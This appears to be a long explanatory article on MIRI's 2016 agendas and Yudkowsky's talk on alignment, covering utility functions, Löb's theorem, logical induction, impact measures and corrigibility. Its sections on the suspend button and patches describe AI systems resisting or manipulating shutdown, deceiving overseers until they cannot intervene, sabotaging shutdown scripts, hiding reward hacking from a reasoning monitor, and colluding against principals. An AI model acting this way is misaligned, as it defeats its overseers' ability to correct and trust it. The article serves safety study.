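# MIRI's 2016 research agendas and Yudkowsky's talk "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start"

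## MIRI in 2016 and its agent foundations programme

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their operators intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked almost entirely on this problem in 2016. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed MIRI in 2016, the institute spent several years mainly explaining and publicising the problems of AI safety, then changed its name and turned to technical research in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky was its best-known theorist and Nate Soares its executive director. The researchers Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch took up a new line of work in 2016.

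*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's older research programme, in mathematics and logic. On 4 May 2016 Taylor announced a second programme, on machine learning, and wrote in MIRI's announcement (2016) that half the team would spend most of its time on it for at least a year. Yudkowsky gave his talk at Stanford the next day. MIRI's *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript of it. The paper behind the new programme followed on 27 July. In the accompanying post, *New paper*, MIRI also gave the 2014 agenda its present name, "agent foundations", and promised a breakthrough on one of its problems within weeks. On 5 August MIRI (2016) published a strategy that divided the staff between the two agendas. The promised breakthrough was *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which came out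 in September and showed how a computer could assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

Both programmes describe AI systems as agents, which are systems that choose actions. A utility function gives every outcome o a number U(o), and the agent takes the action a with the highest expected utility, the sum over outcomes of P(o | a) × U(o). For example, a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain 4. Yudkowsky uses this description because an agent without consistent preferences wastes resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will pay for taxi rides in a circle. Machine learning fits a program's behaviour to data instead of having people write its rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning,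 the system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more.

### Four problems about reliable agents

In 2002, the researchers Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds and mutates candidate designs) to try to make an oscillator. The search produced a makeshift radio that used the tracks on the circuit board to amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the board containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this design. Soares and Fallenstein take the case as a warning that good behaviour in tests is little evidence of how a system will behave if it can find strategies its testers never imagined. Besides testing, they ask for an exact statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why the practical system solves it. The explanation has to wait until such systems exist, but the problem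 can be stated earlier, and they call the search for that statement highly reliable agent design.

MIRI chose problems that it could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered more for safety than for capability, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. In its autumn 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI gave a broader reason for the agenda. It argued that only a small region of the space of possible smarter-than-human systems consists of designs that anyone could align, and that developers will probably miss that region unless they understand how their systems reason. MIRI presented this as a judgement, and much of the dispute about the agenda is over whether to accept it.

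*Naturalized induction* is the problem of how a machine should learn about a world that contains the machine. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory describes an ideal predictor that sees a string of bits one at a time and guesses the next. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could be producing the string, and a program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds actions and rewards. Both theories place the agent outside the world, connected to it only by an input and an output. A real robot is part of the world, since it warms the room whose temperature it is predicting and somebody can unplug it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent of Solomonoff's theory for the robot that would specify which possible worlds contain it, how to rank those worlds by simplicity, and how to score its performance. *Embedded Universal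 Predictive Intelligence* (2025) supplies part of this by proving that there is an oracle whose answers match what a predictor consulting that same oracle would compute. A predictor with such an oracle can model itself without an infinite regress.

*Decision theory* is the study of what makes an action the best one available. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the lone cooperator gets 0. A causal reasoner treats the other player's move as fixed, so defecting gains 1 whatever that move is. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each. But two identical deterministic programs given identical inputs must act the same way, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each. Many causal decision theorists still accept defection because one player's choice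 has no effect on the other's. Soares and Fallenstein reject that answer, but they admit that nobody can yet say what "would happen" if a deterministic program did something it does not do. It is also unclear how far the link between copies extends, such as whether it holds for the same algorithm in another programming language, or for one that agrees only 98% of the time.

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows logically from facts one already knows. For example, a ball dropped into a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine might come out of either of two exits. An observer may know every part of the machine and still not know which exit the ball will take, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows how the machine is built also knows what it will do.

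The fourth problem, *Vingean reflection*, is how to judge an agent smarter than oneself. Existing verification methods might establish that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but they would not work for an AI commanding a whole war, because such an AI is valuable for making plans that nobody foresaw.

### Would unlimited computing power solve it?

Much of this work assumes computers far more powerful than any that could exist. In MIRI's transcript of the talk, Yudkowsky defends this practice with an example from the history of chess machines. The Mechanical Turk was a chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that it had to contain a man. He wrote that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess the opponent's free choices keep interrupting, so no machine like Charles Babbage's calculating engine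 could play. Poe was right that the Turk hid a man but wrong that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by following every move and reply to the end of the game, then working backwards and choosing the best move for whichever side is to play. This answers Poe's objection because the method considers everything the opponent might do. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after Shannon described the method.

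Yudkowsky argues that when people know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they "merely" need faster algorithms, but when they don't know even that, they are confused about what their own question means. He puts most of alignment in the second group, since a programmer with an infinitely fast computer still could not write a friendly AI. He also gives a practical reason for assuming unlimited computing power, which is that it makes proposals simple enough to fit on a whiteboard, where a critic can show that they are wrong.

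The second conclusion is too strong, because some clear questions have no solution on any computer. A famous example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, proved a result much closer to MIRI's own subject. They showed that no program, however much time and memory it has, can compute a function that assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, gives 1 to every theorem, and adds correctly over sentences that provably exclude one another. A weaker version of Yudkowsky's inference still holds. People who have neither an algorithm nor a proof that none exists may well not have understood their question. An impossibility proof needs an exact statement of the problem, and in 2016 nobody had an exact statement of what a friendly AI was.

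The first conclusion is weak for a different reason. Yudkowsky presented AIXI as the answer to how one would build general intelligence with unlimited computing power, but the learning systems that became powerful were not faster versions of AIXI. Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often come before theory, and claim only that theory should come first where mistakes can kill people. Later developments partly support them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes that current training methods produce systems whose own engineers often cannot follow their reasoning except by reading the text the systems produce along the way. AI systems thus became capable without the theory, but also without their engineers understanding how they reason. The chess story cannot show whether a theory of ideal agents would have provided that understanding.

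Assuming unlimited computing power is also useful only for problems that remain difficult under that assumption. Two of the four problems exist only because computing power is limited. A machine that could finish any calculation at once would have little uncertainty about where the ball comes out, and it would have no smarter successor to reason about.

### Trusting a smarter successor

Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe example shows how a solution can avoid the hard part of a problem. A program can rewrite its own code, but should do so only if the new version will pursue the same goal. Before switching, it can test the new version against every possible sequence of moves, at most 9! = 362,880, and confirm that it plays perfectly. This works, but Yudkowsky calls it cheating. The old program has to simulate everything the new one might do, so the new one must be exponentially simpler. The new program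 must also match the old one's idea of perfect play, and with these restrictions an upgrade cannot make the program more intelligent.

He wanted a kind of trust similar to a spectator's confidence in a chess program. The spectator can predict that the program will beat its human opponent but not which move it will make next, since anyone who could always predict its moves would play just as well. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the writer Vernor Vinge. As an agent gets better at something, its individual actions become harder to predict and its success becomes easier to predict. Vingean reflection would give a program the same abstract confidence in its successor.

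MIRI's first attempt put both agents in formal logic. Let T be a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The successor takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The parent, which also reasons in T, would like to argue as follows:

1. If the successor takes action a, then T proves that a is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
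3. So any action the successor takes is safe.

Step 2 requires T to prove □φ → φ for each sentence φ of the form "a is safe". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The parent can therefore accept the successor's proof that an action is safe only if T proves the action safe without relying on the successor. This means checking each action individually again, as with the tic-tac-toe player. If T proved the implication for every φ, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1. (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, is the special case where φ is a contradiction.) The parent could use a stronger theory than its successor, but then each generation would have a weaker theory than the one before.

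Yudkowsky thought the Löbian obstacle was "a dumb kind of obstacle" and guessed that a textbook from 200 years in the future would resolve it in one line. Soares and Fallenstein say that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics, in answer to the objection that real systems will use probabilities rather than proofs. By 2016 MIRI had partial solutions, including a probability predicate that can describe its own values with arbitrarily small error. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the agent. Its agents never believe contradictions, but they do not always know whether they know something, and in the resulting logic Löb's theorem no longer follows. This removes the paradox but leaves open whether such a modest reasoner could justify the very high confidence that a self-rewriting system needs.

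The same theorem helps in the decision problem. FairBot is a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove something about the other. To see why, let φ be "both cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and both will cooperate. Peano arithmetic therefore proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. Levine points out that FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only truths about the programs. Because FairBot's choice depends on what its opponent does, it needs no rule for what counts as a copy.

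This FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Critch found a version that stops after proofs of length k and still cooperates with its copy if k is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves the bounded form of Löb's theorem for its own proof system without assuming the efficiency conditions that Critch relied on. Levine lists the open question of how large k must be among the problems for mathematicians to solve, along with the worry that programs able to read one another could collude against the people they work for.

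### Logical induction

Probability theory requires P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a true one. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it. Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this requirement with one that a limited reasoner can meet, and stated it as a rule about a market.

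Each mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, and a price of 75 cents means 75% confidence. A slow deductive process publishes theorems over time, for instance by publishing, by day n, every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Traders are programs that use the price history to place orders each day, such as "buy three shares of φ, sell two of ψ", and the reasoner must accept these orders at the posted prices. The time a trader takes to compute its strategy may grow no faster than a polynomial in n.

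A market meets the criterion, and is therefore a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader *exploits* it. Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that basic logic still allows, given the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it risks a limited sum for unlimited gains. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and its proof appeared on day 10, a trader who bought one share a day would have risked at most $5 by then and would gain 50 cents every day after. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep the price at 50 cents.

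Self-reference poses a serious problem for the scheme. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Below that price, a share pays $1, so everybody should buy; at 50 cents or above, it pays nothing, so everybody should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by allowing only orders that vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" as the days pass, and sets prices that the supertrader cannot exploit.

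Many good properties follow from this one criterion. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs, and no general proof of the pattern exists. The sentence "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but proving it may take a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth such sentence on day n still tends to 1. If it kept dropping below 1 − ε, a trader could buy at each drop, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least ε and start again. Where no pattern can be found efficiently, prices converge to the observed frequencies, so the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" ends up near 10% if the digits really are hard to predict. A logical inductor also comes to expect its later prices to be better than its present ones. This is a weaker form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem forbids in proofs, though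 it concerns the reasoner's own future opinions, not the actions of a successor.

The guarantees are nearly all about the long run. A market remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the prices could be nonsense for the first billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and since it makes no decisions, it cannot choose which questions to think about. It has 12 of the 17 desirable properties they collected from earlier writers, some of them only in the limit. No computable method could have all 17, because one that becomes fully consistent in the limit cannot also become certain of every general law that holds in every instance.

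Mercier and colleagues show that part of the slowness is unavoidable. The prices on any given day are computable, but the prices they tend towards form a probability function that no program can compute. If there were a computable bound on how long every price takes to settle, a program could wait that long and read off the answer, which their theorem rules out. So even a better market could not guarantee a date by which all its prices will be nearly right. Better guarantees for particular kinds of sentence remain possible, and a practical system would need them.

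MIRI's target for 2020 was a "fully naturalized AIXI", a theory of ideal reasoning for an agent inside its world. In its autumn appeal, MIRI called logical induction a promising step towards that target. Levine proposes a smaller use for the 2016 criterion. A program that meets an unfamiliar opponent could estimate how likely the opponent is to cooperate, and steadily improve that estimate, while FairBot would still be searching for a proof.

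## Yudkowsky's Stanford talk: why a simple goal is hard to give safely

Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Some chance of harm always remains, so a robot that obeyed the law literally would never do anything but try to prevent harm. Yudkowsky (2016), in *The AI Alignment Problem*, asks the smaller question of whether a programmer who could write down any preferences for an arbitrarily capable agent could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. In the talk, the task is to fill a cauldron with water. Yudkowsky first argues that advanced agents behave as if they had utility functions. He then tries to write one for this task and shows how each version goes wrong.

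### Do capable agents have utility functions?

The traveller who pays for taxi rides in a circle has preferences that no utility function can express. The Allais paradox is a less obvious case. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most take the 45% chance. The first answer means that

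U($1M) > 0.9 × U($5M) + 0.1 × U($0).

Halving both sides and adding 0.5 × U($0) to each gives

0.5 × U($1M) + 0.5 × U($0) > 0.45 × U($5M) + 0.55 × U($0),

which is a preference for the 50% chance. No utility function therefore fits both answers.

In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky shows how these answers lose money. A player gets nothing if a coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, a switch decides between the certain million and the 90% gamble. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the flip, the player is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands heads, the player then prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent advanced enough not to waste resources in such ways will behave as if it had consistent probabilities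 and a utility function, whatever its inner workings.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that knowing an agent maximises expected utility tells us almost nothing about what it will do. Grace (2021) illustrates the objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* with a creature that lies twitching on the ground. If we assign utility 1 to whatever the creature does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else, it maximises expected utility. We therefore cannot infer from consistency alone that an agent will gather resources or resist being switched off.

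The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges an earlier step, the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. No utility function represents such preferences. This person could swap the egg and dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But an agent can avoid this kind of loss without having a utility function, by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

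Grace accepts Shah's logic but replies that the question is what advanced AI will probably be like. Suppose a digital assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, pays $7 for an upgrade that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could invent a goal that fits these choices, but if the assistant just favours better memberships and more money, it has wasted money by its own standards. The assistant may then correct itself, its makers may correct it, or a less wasteful competitor may replace it. Grace expects that such changes will usually produce a more effective pursuer of ordinary goals, and hardly ever a twitcher. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure towards correction is, and notes that humans still give the Allais answers.

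Her reply makes this a question about how people build AI, which no theorem can settle. A developer who rewards a system for results in the world pushes it towards goals about the world. The rest of the talk is about agents with such goals.

### One cauldron

The robot's first utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse gives the job of filling the cauldron to an enchanted broom, which keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Yudkowsky admits that a film is not evidence, but he thinks this utility function would have much the same result.

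One reason a simple goal is hard to give safely is that it omits nearly everything people care about. On MIRI's slides, the robot's goal is to fill a cauldron, but the human utility function also includes −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000 if someone dies, "and a whole lot more". These omissions would hardly matter if the robot could only leave the cauldron full or empty. As it becomes more capable, it gains other options, and the one that best satisfies its goal may be terrible by the human utility function.

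The formula also gives the robot no reason to stop. Raising the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.0009 to expected utility, and the formula subtracts nothing for water or effort. Although the utility can never exceed 1, there is no limit to the work a robot might do to get closer to it. Nate Soares repeated the example in a later talk at Google. In the transcript, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he suggests that the robot might add extra buckets because the cauldron could have a leak, or "full" could mean slightly above the brim.

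Penalizing water use would stop the pouring, but the programmer would then have to think of everything else worth penalizing. An impact measure is an attempt to cover any change to the world with a single penalty. The robot's utility becomes 1 − Impact if the cauldron is full and 0 − Impact if it is empty, and the hard part is then defining Impact.

Yudkowsky first tries defining Impact as the number of points the robot's action disturbs in its model of the world, which is a network of causes and effects. This works until the model includes gravity, because every particle the robot moves then pulls on every other particle within reach. Yudkowsky estimates that his own hand accelerates the moon by about 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. Every action now incurs the same penalty, so the penalty no longer favours careful actions.

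His second attempt defines impact as the sum of the distances ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(∅)‖ over all variables, where xᵢ(a) is the value of variable i after action a and xᵢ(∅) is its value if the robot does nothing. A robot that cures a patient's cancer could then reduce its penalty by making sure the patient dies anyway. Because of chaos, almost any action also changes where the air molecules will be in a year, so the robot incurs that penalty in any case and may as well rearrange the atmosphere as it likes. The robot also has an incentive to make everything it can reach look as if it had done nothing, which could include deceiving people.

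In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a robot that builds a house. If the owner moves in, the owner's career and the local economy change, so the robot can lower its impact score by building the house and keeping the owner out. They suggest using a causal model to exempt effects that happen because the goal was achieved. This would exempt the changes in the owner's life, which follow from the finished house, but not stripping the neighbours' houses for materials. However, it would also exempt a collapse caused by bad design, and it would penalize spending money on materials, which the owner would accept. They therefore suggest that the system also ask its operator about possible effects.

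*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) instead gives the agent a set of additional goals, which can be random, and penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. In small grid worlds, this stopped an agent from pushing a box irreversibly into a corner. Faint effects on the moon add little to the penalty, because they leave the agent's abilities as they were. But the measure still depends on which goals the designers include, and it does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones.

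### The suspend button

A robot with the goal of filling a cauldron has a reason to keep its off switch from working, because it can't fill the cauldron while suspended. It might also build other robots to finish the job in case something happens to it. Each action slightly raises the chance of a full cauldron, which is reason enough to take it even without a survival instinct.

Yudkowsky's first remedy is to make the button part of the goal. While the button is off, the robot gets 1 for a full cauldron. Once it is on, the robot gets 1 for suspending itself safely. (He assumes that somebody can define safe suspension, which nobody could.) Suppose that filling succeeds with probability 0.9 and suspending with probability 0.99, and let p be the probability that someone presses the button. Expected utility is

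0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.99 × p = 0.9 + 0.09p.

This rises with p, so the robot gains by pressing the button or getting someone else to press it. If suspending were harder than filling, the robot would gain by keeping people away from the button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) warn in *Corrigibility* that a robot that wants to be shut down but cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it.

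The next remedy came from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could simply take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent. In the talk's version, the robot adds a correction θ to its utility for suspending. θ is the best expected utility available from filling minus the best available from suspending, here 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.09. Expected utility is now

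0.9 × (1 − p) + (0.99 − 0.09) × p = 0.9

for every p, and the robot has no reason to influence the button.

But if the robot disconnects the button, a press no longer suspends anything. Its chance of suspending falls from 0.99 to 0, θ rises from −0.09 to 0.9, and expected utility is still 0.9, so the robot has no reason to keep the button connected. If disconnecting it also raised the chance of filling the cauldron to 0.901, expected utility would be 0.901 whether or not anyone pressed the button, and the robot would disconnect it.

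This happens because the correction changes with the robot's own action, a dependence that the talk's formula leaves out. Soares and colleagues write the correction for a first action a as

f(a) = E[U_normal | not pressed, a] − E[U_suspend | pressed, a].

Fixing the correction permanently at −0.09 would discourage disconnection. With p = 0.1, disconnection would lower expected utility from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.09) = 0.801. But a fixed correction stops balancing the outcomes when circumstances change. If the robot found a better bucket and its chance of filling rose to 0.95, a press would still be worth only 0.9, so the robot would have a reason to prevent the press.

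Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with the changing correction chooses its first action exactly as if it believed that nobody would press the button. While writing software for heavy machinery, for instance, it would make no effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone shuts it down. Acting as if it believed this can also lead the agent to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, and because the agent considers only that case, it values building the arm at 10.

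Yudkowsky's third attempt looks for a policy that is best when the probability of a button press is fixed at the value the policy itself produces. The transcript and slides appear to swap ON and OFF in this formula, since they pair the normal goal with a pressed button. *Utility indifference*, an explanation of the problem on Arbital, puts them in the correct order and shows why such a policy may not exist. Suppose an asteroid will hit Earth with probability 99%, and the AI starts by treating the chance of a press as fixed at 10%. If it commits to pressing the button exactly when the asteroid hits, it calculates that the chance of a hit must also be 10%. But that policy makes a press 99% likely. With the chance of a press fixed at 99%, the best policy is to press exactly when the asteroid misses. That makes a press 1% likely, so the AI switches back. A version that ignores what caused the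 press removes the incentive to link the press to the asteroid. *Utility indifference* suggests that this version would misbehave in another way, by giving almost no probability to the world it is actually in.

Taylor and colleagues set three requirements for a solution. The system must have no incentive to cause or prevent the change of goal, it must have an incentive to preserve its ability to change, and it must hold reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the button. Indifference meets the first requirement in the simplest cases but fails the other two. Soares and colleagues also ask how much time and effort people would want an agent to spend on keeping itself easy to shut down, since an agent that put this above everything else might check its own switch forever.

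Later proposals change the assumptions. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) defends building AI that wants to be shut down, so that an AI that escaped control would switch itself off instead of harming people. Goldstein considers the risk of manipulation "not so serious", though this depends on the AI being able to reach its own switch. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) uses the incomplete preferences described above. It proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, and proves that, under further conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of being shut down earlier or later, so it would have no reason to spend resources changing them. The remaining difficulty is training large models to have such preferences and keep them.

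In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave existing models simple problems to solve on a computer that was about to shut down. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown program in order to finish, even when their instructions told them not to interfere. How often they did this depended heavily on the wording and position of the instructions. This is evidence that training can produce resistance to shutdown, but it doesn't show whether the models had a stable goal to protect, since a model that gives one instruction too much weight would behave the same way.

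### Why Yudkowsky expected patches to fail

Yudkowsky gives two general reasons why advanced AI will not automatically be safe. Goal orthogonality is the claim that an agent can be arbitrarily good at pursuing almost any goal it can evaluate, including making paperclips or diamonds. Instrumental convergence is the claim that different goals call for similar first steps, just as travellers to Toronto and Tokyo both take a taxi to the airport. Gaining resources and computing power and avoiding shutdown would help an agent make either paperclips or diamonds. Orthogonality does not determine which goals developers will actually produce, so Yudkowsky adds a fable about well-meaning developers.

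In Yudkowsky's example, programmers build an AI to produce smiles. At first, the only way it can do this is to make people happy. When it becomes smarter, it thinks of giving them heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. After another upgrade, it plans to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. It also understands that the programmers would change its goal if they knew, which would mean fewer smiles, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky says this is not meant as the most likely outcome. He uses it to illustrate four kinds of failure.

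*Edge instantiation* means that strong optimisation tends to end at an extreme. For example, the most efficient way to make the most smiles may be to cover galaxies with molecule-sized smiling faces. *Unforeseen instantiation* means that the designer does not foresee the extreme. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed giving AI the goal of compressing its observations better, because science and art both do this. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could achieve this goal far better by encrypting a long stream of ones and zeros and then revealing the key, which makes apparent noise very easy to compress.

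A *context disaster* occurs when the best action available to a weak system is harmless but the best one available to a stronger system is harmful. Yudkowsky compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel, since drawing any number from one barrel doesn't guarantee what is in a second. When a patch forbids an option, the agent finds the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the most similar option that the patch doesn't cover. For example, a penalty on drugs doesn't cover the brain's own opiates. Soares and colleagues make the same objection to penalties for deception, which leave the agent searching for forms of deception that the definition missed. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

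The talk then compares alignment with three kinds of engineering. Rockets put parts under stresses that can break components that work elsewhere, and greater intelligence may do the same to an algorithm. A space probe can accept corrections from the ground, but not after a fault that cuts off communication. Cryptographers design against an intelligent opponent, and an AI that searches for ways round its safeguards is also an intelligent opponent. Yudkowsky argues that developers should not run that search even if they expect it to find nothing. The comparisons assume that AI will become capable enough to deceive and outmanoeuvre people. He also discusses very rapid improvement, the assumption people dispute most, but says that most of the disasters do not depend on it.

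Unlike the cauldron robot, today's leading models have no utility function written into them. Developers train a neural network on human writing and then adjust it with rewards. The network learns a great deal about what people mean, so a current assistant would normally understand that filling a cauldron does not include flooding the room. This method does not guarantee that the network has one fixed goal or compares all its options by a single number. The training process is the closest match to the talk's maximiser, because it searches for networks that earn high rewards.

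A patch can fail in that search too. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating on the tests. A second model read its written reasoning and penalised any intention to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the first model still cheated often but stopped revealing the intention in its reasoning. This closely resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, although training could have produced it without the model planning to evade the penalty.

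The claim about context disasters is harder to test because it concerns systems more capable than those available. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined the AI company Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. This judgement is little evidence for or against Yudkowsky's argument, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe would pose a low risk whether or not its successors turned out to be dangerous.

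## The eight research problems of the machine learning agenda

When MIRI announced the machine learning agenda in May 2016, it asked what would happen if techniques like those in use at the time led to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can. In a talk that August, which became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor said the agenda assumed that AGI would resemble a more powerful version of existing machine learning, that it might arrive within a couple of decades, and that task-directed AI was worth building. Taylor was not confident that all of this was true, but thought it plausible enough to deserve attention.

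A task-directed AI carries out a fairly concrete job, such as curing cancer or building a million houses, while people clarify the goal and check the plans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "sovereign" for a more ambitious AI that steers the whole world over the long term. Taylor hoped that task-directed AI would be enough to prevent global catastrophes, so that people could take their time developing anything more ambitious. Ideally, a task-directed AI would need little more computing power than an unsafe competitor.

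Taylor and colleagues require that a solution still work when the system is far more capable, so it can't depend on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. In their example, a program rewarded for its video game score may, as it improves, find a glitch that gives a huge score and stop playing as its programmers intended. Yudkowsky calls this kind of failure a context disaster. Taylor and colleagues have in mind guarantees that a system would, after some period, make no significant mistakes.

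In its July post, MIRI grouped the eight problems by whether the solution reduces the system's autonomy. Three of them do:

- *Inductive ambiguity identification*: making a system notice when its training examples do not settle a case, and ask.
- *Robust human imitation*: making a system do a difficult task the way a trusted person would.
- *Informed oversight*: making a system act in ways that its overseer can judge accurately.

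The other five concern systems that act on their own:

- *Generalizable environmental goals*: giving a system a goal about the world instead of about its sensors.
- *Conservative concepts*: teaching a system a concept that leaves out strange borderline cases.
- *Impact measures*: penalising side effects, as in the attempts to restrain the cauldron robot.
- *Mild optimization*: making a system pursue a goal without trying too hard.
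- *Averting instrumental incentives*: removing a system's reasons to resist shutdown, deceive people or compete for resources.

MIRI hoped that a system combining several of these features would deserve much more confidence than a system with only one. Working on all eight was also a hedge in case some turned out to be unsolvable.

### Inductive ambiguity identification

According to an old story, the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. Researchers then found that all the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, and that the network had learned to measure brightness. Sorting by tank type and sorting by brightness gave the same answers on the training photographs, so the rule the army wanted could not be determined from them alone. A better system would detect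 that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request a label for one.

"Knows what it knows" learning, a method from 2008, does this by keeping every hypothesis that fits the data so far. MIRI's text of the talk presents it as a game in which the learner gets a new input each turn, such as a photograph, and the right answer is a probability. The learner can give an estimate, but it loses the game if the estimate is wrong by more than ε. It can also output "I don't know" and see how a person labels the input. It gives an estimate only when its remaining hypotheses agree to within ε. For a bright photograph of an American tank, the tank-type and brightness hypotheses disagree, so the learner outputs "I don't know", and the person's label counts against one of them.

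Suppose the learner starts with ten hypotheses, one of them is correct, and the labels contain no errors. Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most nine questions and never gives a wrong answer. This holds even if new inputs look nothing like old ones, for instance because the Soviets start disguising their tanks.

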